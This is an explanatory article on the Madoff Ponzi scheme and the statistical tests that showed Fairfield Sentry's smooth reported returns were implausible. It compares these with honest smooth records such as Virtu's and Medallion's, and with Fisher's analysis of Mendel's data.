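# Suspiciously smooth returns: the Madoff fraud, the statistical tests, and the scrutiny of excellent results from AI

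## Madoff's fund and the record it reported

Bernard Madoff was a New York stockbroker and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market who for many years ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays investors with their own money or money from later investors, and makes little or no real profit. Madoff's clients received statements that showed good returns and almost no bad months. Years before he confessed in December 2008, analysts warned that nobody could earn such returns in the way he described. His record is now the standard example of results too steady to be true. It is also relevant to AI systems, because people have begun to ask when good results from them are themselves a reason to check the work.

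### The brokerage, the advisory business and the feeder funds

Madoff founded his firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, in 1960. According to *The Madoff Case*, a secondary account, he built it into one of the largest market makers in over-the-counter shares. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell a share at quoted prices and profits from the difference. The brokerage occupied the 18th and 19th floors of a Manhattan office tower. On the 17th floor, behind a locked door, a handful of clerks and one programmer ran a second business that claimed to invest clients' money.

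The brokerage was real, and its reputation helped the hidden business, but its financial health is less certain. When he pleaded guilty, Madoff insisted that the firm's market making and its trading on its own account were "legitimate, profitable, and successful in all respects". The hearing transcript, *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009), also records the prosecutors' reply that at times the firm could not have operated without cash from the fraud.

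Much of the advisory money came through hedge funds. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. It may borrow, bet on falling prices and trade in options. It usually charges high fees, and it has to disclose less than a fund sold to the general public. A feeder fund collects investors' money and passes it to another manager, in this case Madoff.

The largest feeder fund was Fairfield Sentry Limited, a British Virgin Islands company that placed about 95% of its assets with Madoff, according to the law firm Ogier. Its sponsor was the Fairfield Greenwich Group, founded in 1983 by Walter Noel, a former banker. In a client brochure, the group said it first used the strategy in 1989 and launched its flagship fund in December 1990 (Fairfield Greenwich Group, 2008). The minimum investment was $100,000, and Fairfield Sentry's *Confidential Private Placement Memorandum*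 restricted the shares to foreigners and a limited number of tax-exempt American bodies such as pension trusts and charities.

From October 2004 Fairfield Sentry charged its investors 1% of assets a year and 20% of profits, which are typical hedge fund fees. Oddly, Madoff took neither, though he was supposedly the one managing the money. An email in the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC (2003)) describes how sponsors such as Fairfield Greenwich and Tremont offered funds that Madoff in practice managed, while he charged only brokerage commissions. He later said these were four cents a share, although he never bought the shares. The arrangement also hid his role. SEC staff found that his firm had acted as an unregistered investment adviser, and that Fairfield Greenwich had described it to investors as only the broker executing the fund's trades. He did not register as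 an adviser until 2006.

In its fact sheet for August 2007, Fairfield (2007) named a Citco company as custodian, the institution that is supposed to keep a fund's securities safe. The same sheet placed the strategy in accounts at Madoff's own firm. Madoff had sworn to the SEC in 2006 that his firm had custody of his clients' assets, but there were no securities. Clients' money sat in an account at Chase Manhattan Bank, and Madoff paid withdrawals from it.

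Madoff's firm also wrote both the trade confirmations and the account statements, so comparing them gave an investor no independent check. Madoff admitted that clients could not have discovered from these documents that the trades had never happened. *The Madoff Case* identifies the auditor as Friehling & Horowitz, a three-person practice, and Madoff confessed to filing false certified audit reports. The SEC received two complaints that the auditor was not independent, but a later SEC review found that the agency's examiners had not investigated them.

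### The split-strike conversion

Madoff told clients that he followed a "split-strike conversion", a marketing name for what options traders call a collar. In the version he described, the manager buys shares in 40 to 50 companies from the Standard & Poor's 100 index of large American firms, chosen so that together they move closely with the index. He also buys put options on the index, which pay out if it falls below a set level (the strike price), and sells call options, which oblige him to pay out if the index rises above a higher strike price. Most of the money from selling the calls goes towards the cost of the puts.

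Suppose the index is at 100, the put has a strike of 95, the call has a strike of 105, and both expire in one month. Suppose also that selling the call brings in exactly what the put costs, and that there are no dividends or trading costs.

| Index at month's end | Value of the shares | Put pays | Call costs | Investor holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 95 | −5% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
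| 110 | 110 | 0 | 5 | 105 | +5% |

If *S* is the index at the end of the month, *c* the price received for the call and *p* the price paid for the put, the investor ends with

*S* + max(95 − *S*, 0) − max(*S* − 105, 0) + (*c* − *p*),

plus a little interest on the last term. The put sets a floor under the month's result and the call sets a ceiling over it. Between 95 and 105 neither option pays anything, so the investor gains or loses exactly what the index does. If it ends at 97, he is down 3%. The options cut off the extremes, and they do nothing to turn a mildly bad month into a good one.

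Madoff also claimed to time the market. He said he held the basket only when conditions suited and otherwise kept the money in US Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Clients could not see how he decided when to enter and leave the market, which made it easier to explain why his results did not look like those of a collar.

### The record of Fairfield Sentry

Four measures are enough to describe the record. The *return* is the percentage change in an investment's value over a period, including any income. *Volatility* is the standard deviation of the returns, or their typical distance from their average. It is usually stated per year, and multiplying a monthly figure by the square root of twelve gives the annual one.

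The *Sharpe ratio* is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate (what Treasury bills pay), divided by its volatility. *Correlation* measures how closely two series move together. It ranges from −1, when they move in exactly opposite directions, through 0, when they have no linear relation, to +1, when they move together exactly.

Each feeder fund deducted its own fees before reporting returns, so one feeder's returns do not represent those of the others, still less those of Madoff's fund as a whole. Analysts have studied Fairfield Sentry's record the most. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) compares its 215 monthly returns from December 1990 to October 2008 with those of the Standard & Poor's 500, the broader index of large American companies, with dividends reinvested.

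| December 1990 to October 2008 | Fairfield Sentry | S&P 500 with dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 10.59% | 9.64% |
| Annual volatility | 2.45% | 14.28% |
| $100 became | $603.80 | $433.03 |

Fairfield Sentry's level of return was ordinary. The index averaged only about one percentage point a year less. The gap in final wealth looks larger partly because fluctuations slow compound growth. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain turns $100 into $99. Even so, the index's $433 represents compound growth of about 8.5% a year, against 10.6% for Fairfield Sentry, and many honest managers have beaten the index by two points a year for a while.

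The index's returns fluctuated nearly six times as much as Fairfield Sentry's. As a rule of thumb, about two years in three fall within one standard deviation of the average. That range runs from a loss of 5% to a gain of 24% for the index, and from a gain of 8% to a gain of 13% for Fairfield Sentry. Bernard and Boyle put the fund's Sharpe ratio at 2.47. The risk-free rate implied by that figure gives the index a ratio of roughly 0.35. They also noticed that the value of an investment in the fund grew almost in a straight line, while their simulation of a split-strike conversion over the same months fluctuated far more.

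Sherwood News' *Madoff's marvellous returns*, using the monthly table in Bernard and Boyle's article, reports gains in 198 of 215 months and a worst monthly loss of 0.64%. One of the other 17 months, December 2002, was exactly flat, which leaves 16 losing months in almost eighteen years.

A monthly listing of the fund's reported returns to July 2007, among the court exhibits in the Madoff Trustee's *Fairfield Sentry Limited Return Stream* (2022), includes 14 losing months. Those losses add up to about 2.6%, less than the fund's reported gain in July 2002 alone (3.29%). The fund reported no losses in the 76 months from September 1995 through December 2001.

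Fairfield's August 2007 fact sheet listed "Only 14 down months since inception" as one of the fund's selling points. It also reported a correlation of 0.32 between the fund and the S&P 100, the index whose shares the fund was supposed to be holding. Over the same period, the index at one point fell 49% from its peak, while the fund's largest fall was 0.64%.

Sources differ on how many losing months Fairfield Sentry reported. *The Rat Without Tail* recounts that Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who wrote to the SEC about Madoff in 2005, found only seven in the fund's first fourteen and a half years, whereas the later listing has 13 for those years. The difference probably comes from fees. When Fairfield Sentry introduced its 1% annual management fee in October 2004, it restated all its earlier returns as if investors had always paid it. The fee lowers each month's return by about 0.08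 percentage points, and six of the 13 losses are 0.09% or less. Without the restatement, those six would probably have appeared as tiny gains or zero returns.

### Collapse, sentence and recoveries

Accounts differ on when the fraud began. Madoff told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that it began in the early 1990s, during a recession, when he felt obliged to deliver the results his institutional clients expected. Prosecutors said it began no later than the 1980s. According to The Jewish Press (2024), a former trader testified that false record-keeping went back to the early 1970s. The SEC looked into the firm more than once while the fraud was under way, and the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* describes at length how the agency missed it.

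The scheme ended during the financial crisis of 2008, and Bernard and Boyle thought it would probably have continued without the crisis. In December Madoff told his sons that the fund was a lie, according to the FBI's account in InvestmentNews' *Madoff pleads guilty to huge financial swindle*. Agents arrested him on 11 December, and four days later a court appointed the lawyer Irving Picard as trustee to liquidate the firm. On 12 March 2009 Madoff pleaded guilty to 11 counts, including securities fraud, money laundering and perjury. On 29 June Judge Denny Chin gave him the maximum sentence of 150 years. He died in prison in April 2021, aged 82.

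At the end, Madoff's statements credited clients with nearly $65 billion, most of which was invented profit. Clients had paid in about $20 billion that they had not got back, according to Picard in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*. InvestmentNews' *Madoff victims get early holiday gift with $1.1M checks* (2016) gives an older estimate of $17.5 billion.

Recoveries are meaningful only when compared with the smaller sum. By 21 August 2026 the Madoff Trustee (2026) had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.485 billion, much of it from feeder funds, banks and clients who had withdrawn more than they put in. His seventeen distributions add up to 72.848% of each allowed claim. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed American brokers, also advances up to $500,000 per claim. With that advance, any claim up to about $1.84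 million works out to be paid in full. SIPC (2026) reports that customers had been sent nearly $15.38 billion, including advances, as of the latest distribution in February 2026.

People who had invested through Fairfield Sentry or another feeder were not customers in this sense, because an appeals court held in February 2013 that only those with accounts in their own names at Madoff's firm qualified (Madoff Trustee, 2025). Feeder investors had to seek recovery from their own fund's liquidators or from the separate Madoff Victim Fund, which the US Department of Justice set up from forfeited assets and opened to indirect investors. The Victim Fund announced its last payment, of $131.4 million, at the end of 2024. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the fund's 38,860 individual victims, together with schools, charities and pension plans, would by then have recovered an average of 93.71%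 of their proven losses.

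## When very good results count as evidence of a problem

People who call a set of results "too good to be true" may mean that the average is very high, that the results vary very little, that they stay the same when conditions that should affect them change, or that hardly any of them are bad.

Madoff's record, as Fairfield Sentry reported it, had the last three of these properties. Its average return was ordinary.

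The fund's low volatility mostly explains why it reported so few losing months, so the scarcity of losses adds little further evidence. If monthly returns with the fund's average and volatility followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 23 of 215 months would show a loss, compared with the 16 the fund reported.

Some investments are normally steady and free from losses. A US Treasury bill held to maturity is both, whatever the share market does. Fairfield Sentry's record was odd because it combined the return of shares with something close to that steadiness, even though its strategy was supposed to hold shares.

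### Bayes' rule and the rival explanations

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 99 means one fraud for every 99 honest managers. For a record *E*,

odds of fraud after seeing *E* = odds of fraud before × P(*E* | fraud) / P(*E* | honest).

P(*E* | fraud) is the probability of such a record if the manager is a fraud, and P(*E* | honest) is its probability if he is honest. The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the record is under one explanation than under the other.

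Take an invented group in which one manager in a hundred is a fraud. If half of the frauds and 1% of the honest managers would report a certain record, the likelihood ratio is 50. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 50 to 99, which is a probability of about one in three. If half of the honest managers would report it too, the ratio is 1, and the record leaves the odds where they were, however splendid it looks. If honest managers produce such records more often than frauds do, the record counts in the manager's favour. A good record counts against its author only if it is more probable under a bad explanation than under an honest one. (The share of frauds at the start matters as much as the ratio, which causes trouble for any attempt to screen funds in bulk.)

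For an investment record the main explanations are skill, luck, hidden risk, a real but undisclosed source of profit, and fabrication.

Luck is the easiest explanation to dismiss in Madoff's case. On the same normal approximation, a fund with the index's average and volatility would lose money in about 90 of 215 months. The chance of 16 or fewer losing months is so small that it would not matter how many funds one had searched to find this one. Skill is harder to rule out, since a good manager raises his average return and avoids some losses. But a manager who holds a basket of large shares is still exposed to their common risk.

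Hidden risk can produce an excellent record for years. A fund that sells insurance against crashes might earn 1% in 99 months out of 100 and lose half its value in the other. The chance that it shows no loss over five years is 0.99^60, or about 55%. Over 215 months, the chance falls to about 12%. A long record therefore makes hidden risk a less likely explanation, especially if it includes the kind of event that should have caused the loss. Fairfield Sentry's record included a fall of nearly half in the share market.

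An undisclosed source of profit might be a trading method the manager wants to keep from competitors, or something illegal such as buying ahead of his customers' orders. Either way the profits are real, and the returns alone may look just like returns earned by skill. A manager who fabricates his profits can make the record as smooth as he likes, and he has good reason to, because large losses frighten investors into withdrawing.

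### Smooth and high returns that were real

Virtu Financial is a high-frequency trading firm that uses computers to buy and sell very rapidly, mostly as a market maker. In March 2014, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Themis Trading's *12 Facts From The Virtu S-1 That You May Have Missed* (2014) noted at the time that the figure had received a good deal of press attention. An amended version of Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), from April, extends the count to 1,278 days, from January 2009 to February 2014, still with one loss. The 40 added days are those of 2014.

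Virtu's record is much smoother than Madoff's, even though the firm reported that about 49.6% of its trades in the first quarter of 2014 made no profit. These facts are consistent because Virtu made about 3.2 million trades a day.

Suppose that the average profit on a trade is only 0.02 of its standard deviation, so that a single trade loses money about 49% of the time. When *N* such trades are independent, their total profit grows in proportion to *N*, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*N*. The day's average profit, measured in the day's standard deviations, is therefore

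0.02 × √*N*.

With 22,500 trades a day, √*N* is 150 and the daily average is 3 standard deviations above zero, so a losing day is one that falls more than 3 standard deviations below the average. If daily results are normally distributed, that happens about once in 740 days, or 1.7 times in 1,238 days. Virtu had one losing day in that period.

The calculation shows that an honest process can produce such a record, though it is not an exact model of Virtu. If all 3.2 million trades had been independent, with the same small edge, average daily income would have been about 36 standard deviations above zero. The filing's chart of daily income implies an average of roughly $1.5 million and a standard deviation of roughly $0.5 million, which puts the average only about 3 standard deviations above zero. Many of the trades must therefore have gained or lost together.

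The normal distribution also fits the bad days poorly. With that average and standard deviation, it predicts about two dozen days with a profit between zero and $0.5 million, but Virtu had none. According to Bloomberg's *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, the single loss happened because the firm missed a special dividend on a share, which threw off its model. The loss therefore came from an operational mistake rather than the usual variation in trading results.

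Critics of high-frequency trading explained the record differently, taking it as a sign that fast traders had an unfair advantage (Fortune, 2015). The near absence of losses cannot show whether the advantage was unfair, because it is about as probable with a fair one. The record is much weaker evidence of fabrication. Virtu traded on exchanges that kept their own records, and it told investors that its system continuously compared its records with theirs. It also treated surprising results as a reason to stop and investigate. The system froze any strategy whose revenue went outside preset limits and alerted managers.

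Madoff's stated strategy had nothing like Virtu's number of separate bets, only a basket of 40 to 50 shares that moved with the index. If each share has volatility σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the volatility of an equal holding of *N* shares is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

With 45 independent shares, this would be about 0.15σ. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between the shares, it is 0.56σ, about the same as for three independent shares. Adding more shares barely reduces it, because their common risk does not average out. Madoff's options also could not turn one position in the market into thousands of unrelated ones.

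Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the usual example of a very high return that was real. It trades by computer on statistical patterns in prices, and by most accounts it earned far more than Madoff ever claimed, for about three decades. Judged by average return alone, Medallion would have been the more suspicious of the two. But the firm long ago closed the fund to outsiders and has run it mainly for its own staff, which makes a Ponzi scheme unlikely because such a scheme needs a supply of new investors.

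### Fisher's test of Mendel's peas

Scientific data can also fit a theory too well. The best-known case involves Gregor Mendel, the monk whose experiments with pea plants in the 1850s and 1860s founded genetics. His theory predicted simple ratios among the offspring of his crosses, such as three round seeds to one wrinkled. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher asked whether Mendel's counts were closer to these ratios than would be expected by chance.

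Fisher tested Mendel's results with the chi-square statistic. For each category, one squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. In one experiment Mendel counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. The statistic is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or about 0.26. If the theory is true, its average value in an experiment with two categories is 1. Scientists usually worry when the total is too large, because that means the theory fits badly, but Fisher found that the total over all the experiments was too small. It was 41.6, when it should have been about 84.

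Fisher's table implies that a fit as good as Mendel's would occur by chance about 7 times in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2010) and estimated 2 in 100,000.

A second finding concerned how Mendel tested whether a plant carried a hidden trait. He grew ten of its offspring and looked for the trait among them. Each offspring of a carrier has a three in four chance of not showing the trait, so the probability that none of the ten shows it is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Mendel would have misclassified those carriers as non-carriers, so he should have found about 377.5 carriers among 600 plants. He reported 399, close to the 400 that his theory predicted without correcting for this error.

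Fisher calculated that chance would produce so convenient a deviation once in 29 trials. The likelihood ratio is more modest, since a count of 399 is only about five times more probable if the counts centred on 400 than if they centred on 377.5. The ratio would be higher for the hypothesis that someone deliberately pulled the counts towards 400. Another experiment deviated in the same way, and Fisher put the chance of the combined deviation at one in 444. For that second experiment, he had to assume that Mendel again grew ten offspring per plant, which Mendel did not say, and he conceded that fifteen per plant would remove most of the discrepancy.

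Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, but he suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" rather than Mendel. Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, recounts that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon had already seen the suspiciously close fit in 1901 and wrote to a colleague that Mendel was "either a black liar, or a wonderful man". The problem became a public controversy only in the 1960s.

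Later replies offer explanations short of fraud. Pires and Branco supposed that Mendel repeated an experiment when its result was in the worst-fitting fifth, and reported the better of the two results. Under that rule, a fit at least as good as Mendel's would occur about a third of the time. Mendel did repeat one experiment that had gone badly, but he published both results. He also mentioned further experiments without giving their counts, so selective reporting is plausible. Pires and Branco do not claim to have shown that he followed their rule.

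Ellis, Hofer and colleagues argue in *Mendel's pea crosses* (2019) that there is nothing remarkable to explain. Earlier analysts had left out four plants that Mendel described as extreme cases. With these included, the statistic for 88 ratios adds up to between 86 and 91, close to the expected 88. But Mendel had picked the four out of some 500 plants because they were extreme, and they alone contribute about 41 to the total. The remaining 84 ratios add up to only 45 to 49. The paper's stronger argument is that some experiments may have used the same plants, in which case Fisher should not have treated them as independent.

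Mendel's basic ratios were right, so data can fit even a true theory too well. Fisher's test is good evidence against the simplest account, that Mendel made independent counts and reported a fair sample of them. It is much weaker evidence about what happened instead, because inventing counts, classifying doubtful seeds in the theory's favor and reporting results selectively would all improve the fit.

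### Why unanimous witnesses can be less convincing

Agreement among witnesses can become suspicious in a similar way. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) considered a police line-up in which each witness separately tries to pick out the criminal. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. They also allowed for a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because only the suspect matches the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

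If guilt and innocence are equally probable at the start, and every witness picks the suspect, these figures give the following results.

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

At first each identification makes guilt more probable. But in a fair line-up about half of the witnesses should miss even a guilty suspect, so a long unanimous run is hard to explain unless the line-up was biased. Thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in about one in 5,000 fair line-ups and about one in four biased ones. That difference eventually outweighs the rarity of bias. Confidence in guilt peaks at three witnesses, below 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the peak comes at five, and ten unanimous witnesses are still less convincing than three.

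The probability of guilt falls back towards its initial 50% but not below it. The witnesses' unanimity shows that the line-up would probably have produced the same result whether or not the suspect was guilty, so their testimony is worth little as evidence either way. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him.

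The exact numbers depend on strong assumptions. Gunn and colleagues assume that a line-up is either fair or severely biased, and that any bias affects every witness equally. If a biased line-up still distinguished slightly between guilty and innocent suspects, confidence would eventually rise again as more witnesses agreed. If witnesses in a fair line-up were almost always right, unanimity would be expected and would give little reason for doubt.

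Smooth investment returns are suspicious only if the process said to have produced them should have produced more uneven ones. A market maker with thousands of small, nearly unrelated trades should have few losing days, and a long run of them would be surprising, while a manager who holds a basket of large shares should have bad months when those shares fall. Madoff described his strategy, so outsiders could work out what honest results from it could have looked like. He kept secret only how he timed the market, so any defence of his record had to rest on that timing.

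## Whether Madoff's stated strategy could have produced his returns

A plausibility limit is the best result that a stated method could produce, calculated without relying on the reported result. For the split-strike conversion, the calculation uses index returns, the interest rate and option prices, all of which are public. If a manager's record is better than the limit, he did not earn it in the way he described, but the comparison does not show what he did instead.

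Moving a collar's strikes closer together lowers the volatility, but it also pulls the expected return down towards that of Treasury bills. If the strikes are very far from the index, the options almost never pay out, and the investor in effect just owns the shares. If the put and the call both have a strike of 100, the investor ends with 100, apart from the option premiums, whatever the index does. That position has no risk, so it earns the risk-free rate, as a Treasury bill would.

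### A simulation of the strategy

Bernard and Boyle simulated the strategy month by month in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*. Their investor starts in December 1990 with a holding in the S&P 500. He buys a put with a strike 5% below the index and sells a call with a strike 5% above it, both expiring in one month. At the end of the month he settles the options in cash, selling some shares if he has to, and collects his dividends. He then puts everything back into the index and repeats the process, for a total of 215 months.

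Bernard and Boyle priced the options with the Black-Scholes formula, which calculates an option's value from the index level, the strike price, the time to expiry, the interest rate and the expected volatility. For expected volatility, they used the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply, which averaged 19.24% over the period. They ignored trading costs.

| December 1990 to October 2008 | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
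|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated split-strike conversion | 11.68% | 10.72% | 0.657 |
| Fairfield Sentry | 10.59% | 2.45% | 2.47 |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% | about 0.35 |

The simulated strategy earned slightly more than Fairfield Sentry, but its returns fluctuated more than four times as much. An investor could have reduced the fluctuations to the fund's level by putting 23% of his money in the strategy and the rest in Treasury bills, which paid about 4.6% a year. He would then have earned about 6.2% a year.

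Even that is too generous, because the simulation used the same volatility to price both options. In real markets, investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so puts with strike prices below the index cost more, relative to the formula, than calls with strike prices above it, a pattern called the volatility skew. In the market prices Bernard and Boyle examined, the average implied volatility was 20.34% for the puts and 14.92% for the calls.

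A simple example reproduces the effect, using an index at $100, an interest rate of 4% and a dividend yield of 2%. At a volatility of 19.24%, the formula values the call at about 63 cents and the put at about 49 cents. With the skewed volatilities, the call brings in only 31 cents and the put costs 57 cents. The investor is 40 cents worse off each month, or about $4.80 a year on every $100. Bernard and Boyle's full simulation gives almost the same loss, about 5 percentage points of yearly return. That leaves a return of about 6.7% a year, some two points more than Treasury bills paid. At the skewed prices, the calls covered little more than half the cost of the puts, although Fairfield Sentry told investors that the calls would largely finance the puts.

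The comparison also understates the return Madoff needed, because Fairfield Sentry's returns are net of its fees. With those fees added back, he would have had to earn roughly 14% a year.

Riskdata, a London firm that sells risk software, simulated the strategy while varying the options' strikes, their maturity and how often the manager replaced them. According to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*, none of these versions reproduced the reported returns, and the best only matched the S&P 100. The simulated returns also depended heavily on share prices and market volatility, whereas those of Madoff's funds hardly did.

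In *The Rat Without a Tail*, Forray (2009) used Fairfield Sentry's reported returns to infer which options the strategy would have required. To keep losses as small as the fund's, the put's strike price could be no more than about 0.5% below the index, and the fund's reported gains suggested a call with a strike price 2% to 3% above it. She estimated that such options would reduce the average monthly return by about 0.5 percentage points. The S&P 100 returned 0.85% a month, so the strategy should have earned about 0.35%, no better than Treasury bills, but the fund reported 0.90%.

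Another difficulty is that such tight strikes limit the size of the losses but barely change their number. Using Forray's average and volatility for the S&P 100, the index should fall by more than 0.5% in about 80 of 215 months. In each of those months the investor would lose the 0.5% plus what he had paid for the options, or roughly 1% in total. Fairfield Sentry reported 16 losing months, all with smaller losses.

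### Limits from option theory

A simulation covers one stretch of history. Bernard and Boyle also derived what the strategy should do in a simplified market, where the index has constant volatility and the options have the prices that the Black-Scholes formula gives them. In such a market no combination of the index, bills and options can have a Sharpe ratio above

√(exp(((μ − *r*)/σ)² × *T*) − 1),

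where μ is the index's expected growth rate, *r* the interest rate, σ the index's volatility and *T* the period in years. Bernard and Boyle took a growth rate of 10%, an interest rate of 4%, a volatility of 20% and a period of one year, which gives √(e^0.09 − 1), or 0.307. With strikes equally far above and below the index, the lowest possible ratio is 0.243. Simply holding the index gives about 0.288 on these assumptions, so the options can improve it only slightly.

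Their own simulated ratio of 0.657 is more than twice this maximum, and they call the result very surprising. The skew explains much of it, since the simulated investor sold his calls for more than the market would have paid. This also shows that the limit holds only when options trade at the model's prices. In a real market, a manager who sells expensive options and buys cheap ones can exceed it.

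Some honest managers may have improved on the index by more than the model's maximum. Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned the SEC about Madoff, had worked on a real, similar product at Rampart Investment Management in Boston. He reported that it delivered about two thirds of the market's return with a third of the risk. If Treasury bills paid 5% and the index returned 15%, the product's Sharpe ratio would be 50% higher than the index's, while the model's maximum improvement is only about 6%.

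Fairfield Sentry's Sharpe ratio was seven times the index's, and no reasonable change to the assumptions closes that gap. For the theoretical maximum to reach Fairfield Sentry's 2.47, the index would have to grow about 44 percentage points a year faster than Treasury bills. This assumes that the index's volatility stays at 20% and that the ratio is measured monthly and annualised, as it was for Fairfield Sentry.

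The second theoretical limit is a minimum correlation between the strategy and the index. With the same illustrative numbers, Bernard and Boyle found that the correlation stays above 0.732. It approaches that value as the two strikes converge, when the position is little more than a bet on whether the index will finish above or below them. That bet still tends to win when the market rises and lose when it falls. Over one month instead of a year, their formula gives a minimum of about 0.79. Fairfield Sentry reported a correlation of about 0.3.

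The fund's *beta* was 0.06. Beta is the average change in a fund's return that goes with a change of one percentage point in the index's return. It equals the correlation multiplied by the fund's volatility and divided by the index's:

0.32 × 2.45 / 14.28 = 0.055.

A beta of 0.06 means the fund would typically do only 0.6 percentage points worse than usual when the index fell by 10%. Forray found a real fund that used a split-strike conversion on various share indexes and had a beta of 0.42.

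Correlation is the better test here because keeping a fixed share of a fund in Treasury bills lowers its beta but doesn't change its correlation. Markopolos confused the two measures. In the *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he told Congress that the returns had a correlation of only 6% with the S&P 500, when he expected about 50% and would have accepted anything from 30% to 60%. The 6% was actually the beta, and the correlation was about 0.3, on the edge of the range he considered normal. His conclusion was still right, because that range was too generous for a fund that always held the collar.

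The exact figure of 0.732 depends on the model, but the correlation with the index has to be substantial whichever model is used. If an investor holds the collar to the end of the month, a higher index at that point never lowers his return, whatever the options cost. His returns therefore have to rise and fall with the index, unless he is sometimes out of the market or his shares behave differently from the index.

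Bernard and Boyle also applied a performance measure that Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues had designed so that managers could not inflate it by trading options. Fairfield Sentry scored the equivalent of 6% a year above the risk-free rate, however much the investor disliked risk, and beat both the index and the simulated strategy. The measure guards against misleading uses of real returns, but its calculation assumes that the reported returns are real, so a well-invented record scores very highly.

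### Stock picking and market timing

In a 2009 working paper that Bernard and Boyle discuss, Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang constructed a split-strike conversion that resembled Madoff's record. It needed shares that beat the index by 8.5 percentage points a year. They ignored the skew, so the shares would have had to beat the index by even more. Bernard and Boyle remark that a manager who could pick shares that well would not have needed to buy so much protection.

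Such a manager would also have had trouble keeping his returns smooth. Index options protect against falls in the index, and they do nothing when the chosen shares do worse than the index. Suppose that Madoff's basket had the same volatility as the S&P 500 and a very high correlation with it, 0.95. The part of its movement unrelated to the index would still have a volatility of

14.28% × √(1 − 0.95²) = 4.5%,

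which is nearly twice Fairfield Sentry's total. The correlation would have to exceed 0.985 to bring this part alone below 2.45%, and a basket that close to the index has little room to beat it by 8.5 points a year.

Markopolos made a cruder version of this argument. If one of 33 equal holdings went bankrupt, the fund would lose 3% that month, and he thought it almost impossible to avoid heavy losses on single shares for more than seven years. He overstated the danger, because very large companies rarely go bankrupt, but smaller falls in single shares are common enough that the fund should have lost money more often than it reported.

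Market timing is a better defence, because money in Treasury bills has almost no volatility and no correlation with shares. Suppose that in each month Madoff was either wholly in the market or wholly in bills. Fairfield Sentry beat bills by about 0.5 percentage points a month on average, with a monthly volatility of 0.71. If he was in the market for a fraction *f* of the months and beat bills in those months by an average of *g* points, then

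*f* × *g* = 0.504 and *f* × *g*² ≤ 0.71² + 0.504² = 0.758.

Dividing the second expression by the first shows that *g* is at most 1.5, so *f* is at least a third, and Madoff must have been in the market for at least 72 of the 215 months. He could not have made his money in a few spectacular months, because the record would then have been more uneven.

In an ordinary month, the S&P 500 had about a 36% chance of losing more than 0.64%, the fund's worst monthly loss. The chance that 72 months chosen at random would all avoid such a loss is (1 − 0.36)^72, or about one in a hundred trillion. This calculation is rough because Madoff could have entered and left the market within a month, but the probability is low enough to rule out lucky timing.

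A manager who knew when shares would rise could produce almost any record he wanted, so no limit calculated from past returns can rule out real foresight. The objections are that nobody else seems to have had such an ability and that someone who had it would hardly sell calls that capped his gains.

Madoff's supposed moves into cash did not always fit his returns either. An investor told Markopolos that Madoff had gone entirely into cash in December 1999. The next month, the S&P 500 lost 5.09%, while the record Markopolos was studying showed a gain of 2.72%. Treasury bills then paid only about 0.5% a month, so Madoff would have had to return to the market during the month and catch one of its rises to earn the rest.

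### The size of the options market

Markopolos also asked whether enough options existed. His calculation is in an early submission that he emailed to the agency again in March 2001, now in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001). It relies on *open interest*, the number of option contracts outstanding at the end of a trading day. Each contract on the S&P 100 covers $100 times the level of the index. On 2 May 2000 there were 102,745 open call contracts on the Chicago Board Options Exchange and the index stood at 776.75, so all of the calls together covered

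102,745 × $100 × 776.75 = $7.98 billion.

The 122,731 open put contracts covered $9.5 billion. Markopolos thought Madoff was managing from $3 billion to more than $7 billion, and one feeder fund said Madoff sold calls and bought puts to the full value of his shares.

Markopolos concluded that there were not enough options for Madoff's hedging. This goes slightly further than his own figures support. Hedging $3 billion would take about 38,600 call contracts, or 38% of the market, and hedging $7 billion would take about 90,100, or 88%. The figures also come from a single day, when Madoff might have been holding Treasury bills, and open interest has no fixed limit, since a new buyer and seller can create a contract by agreeing on one.

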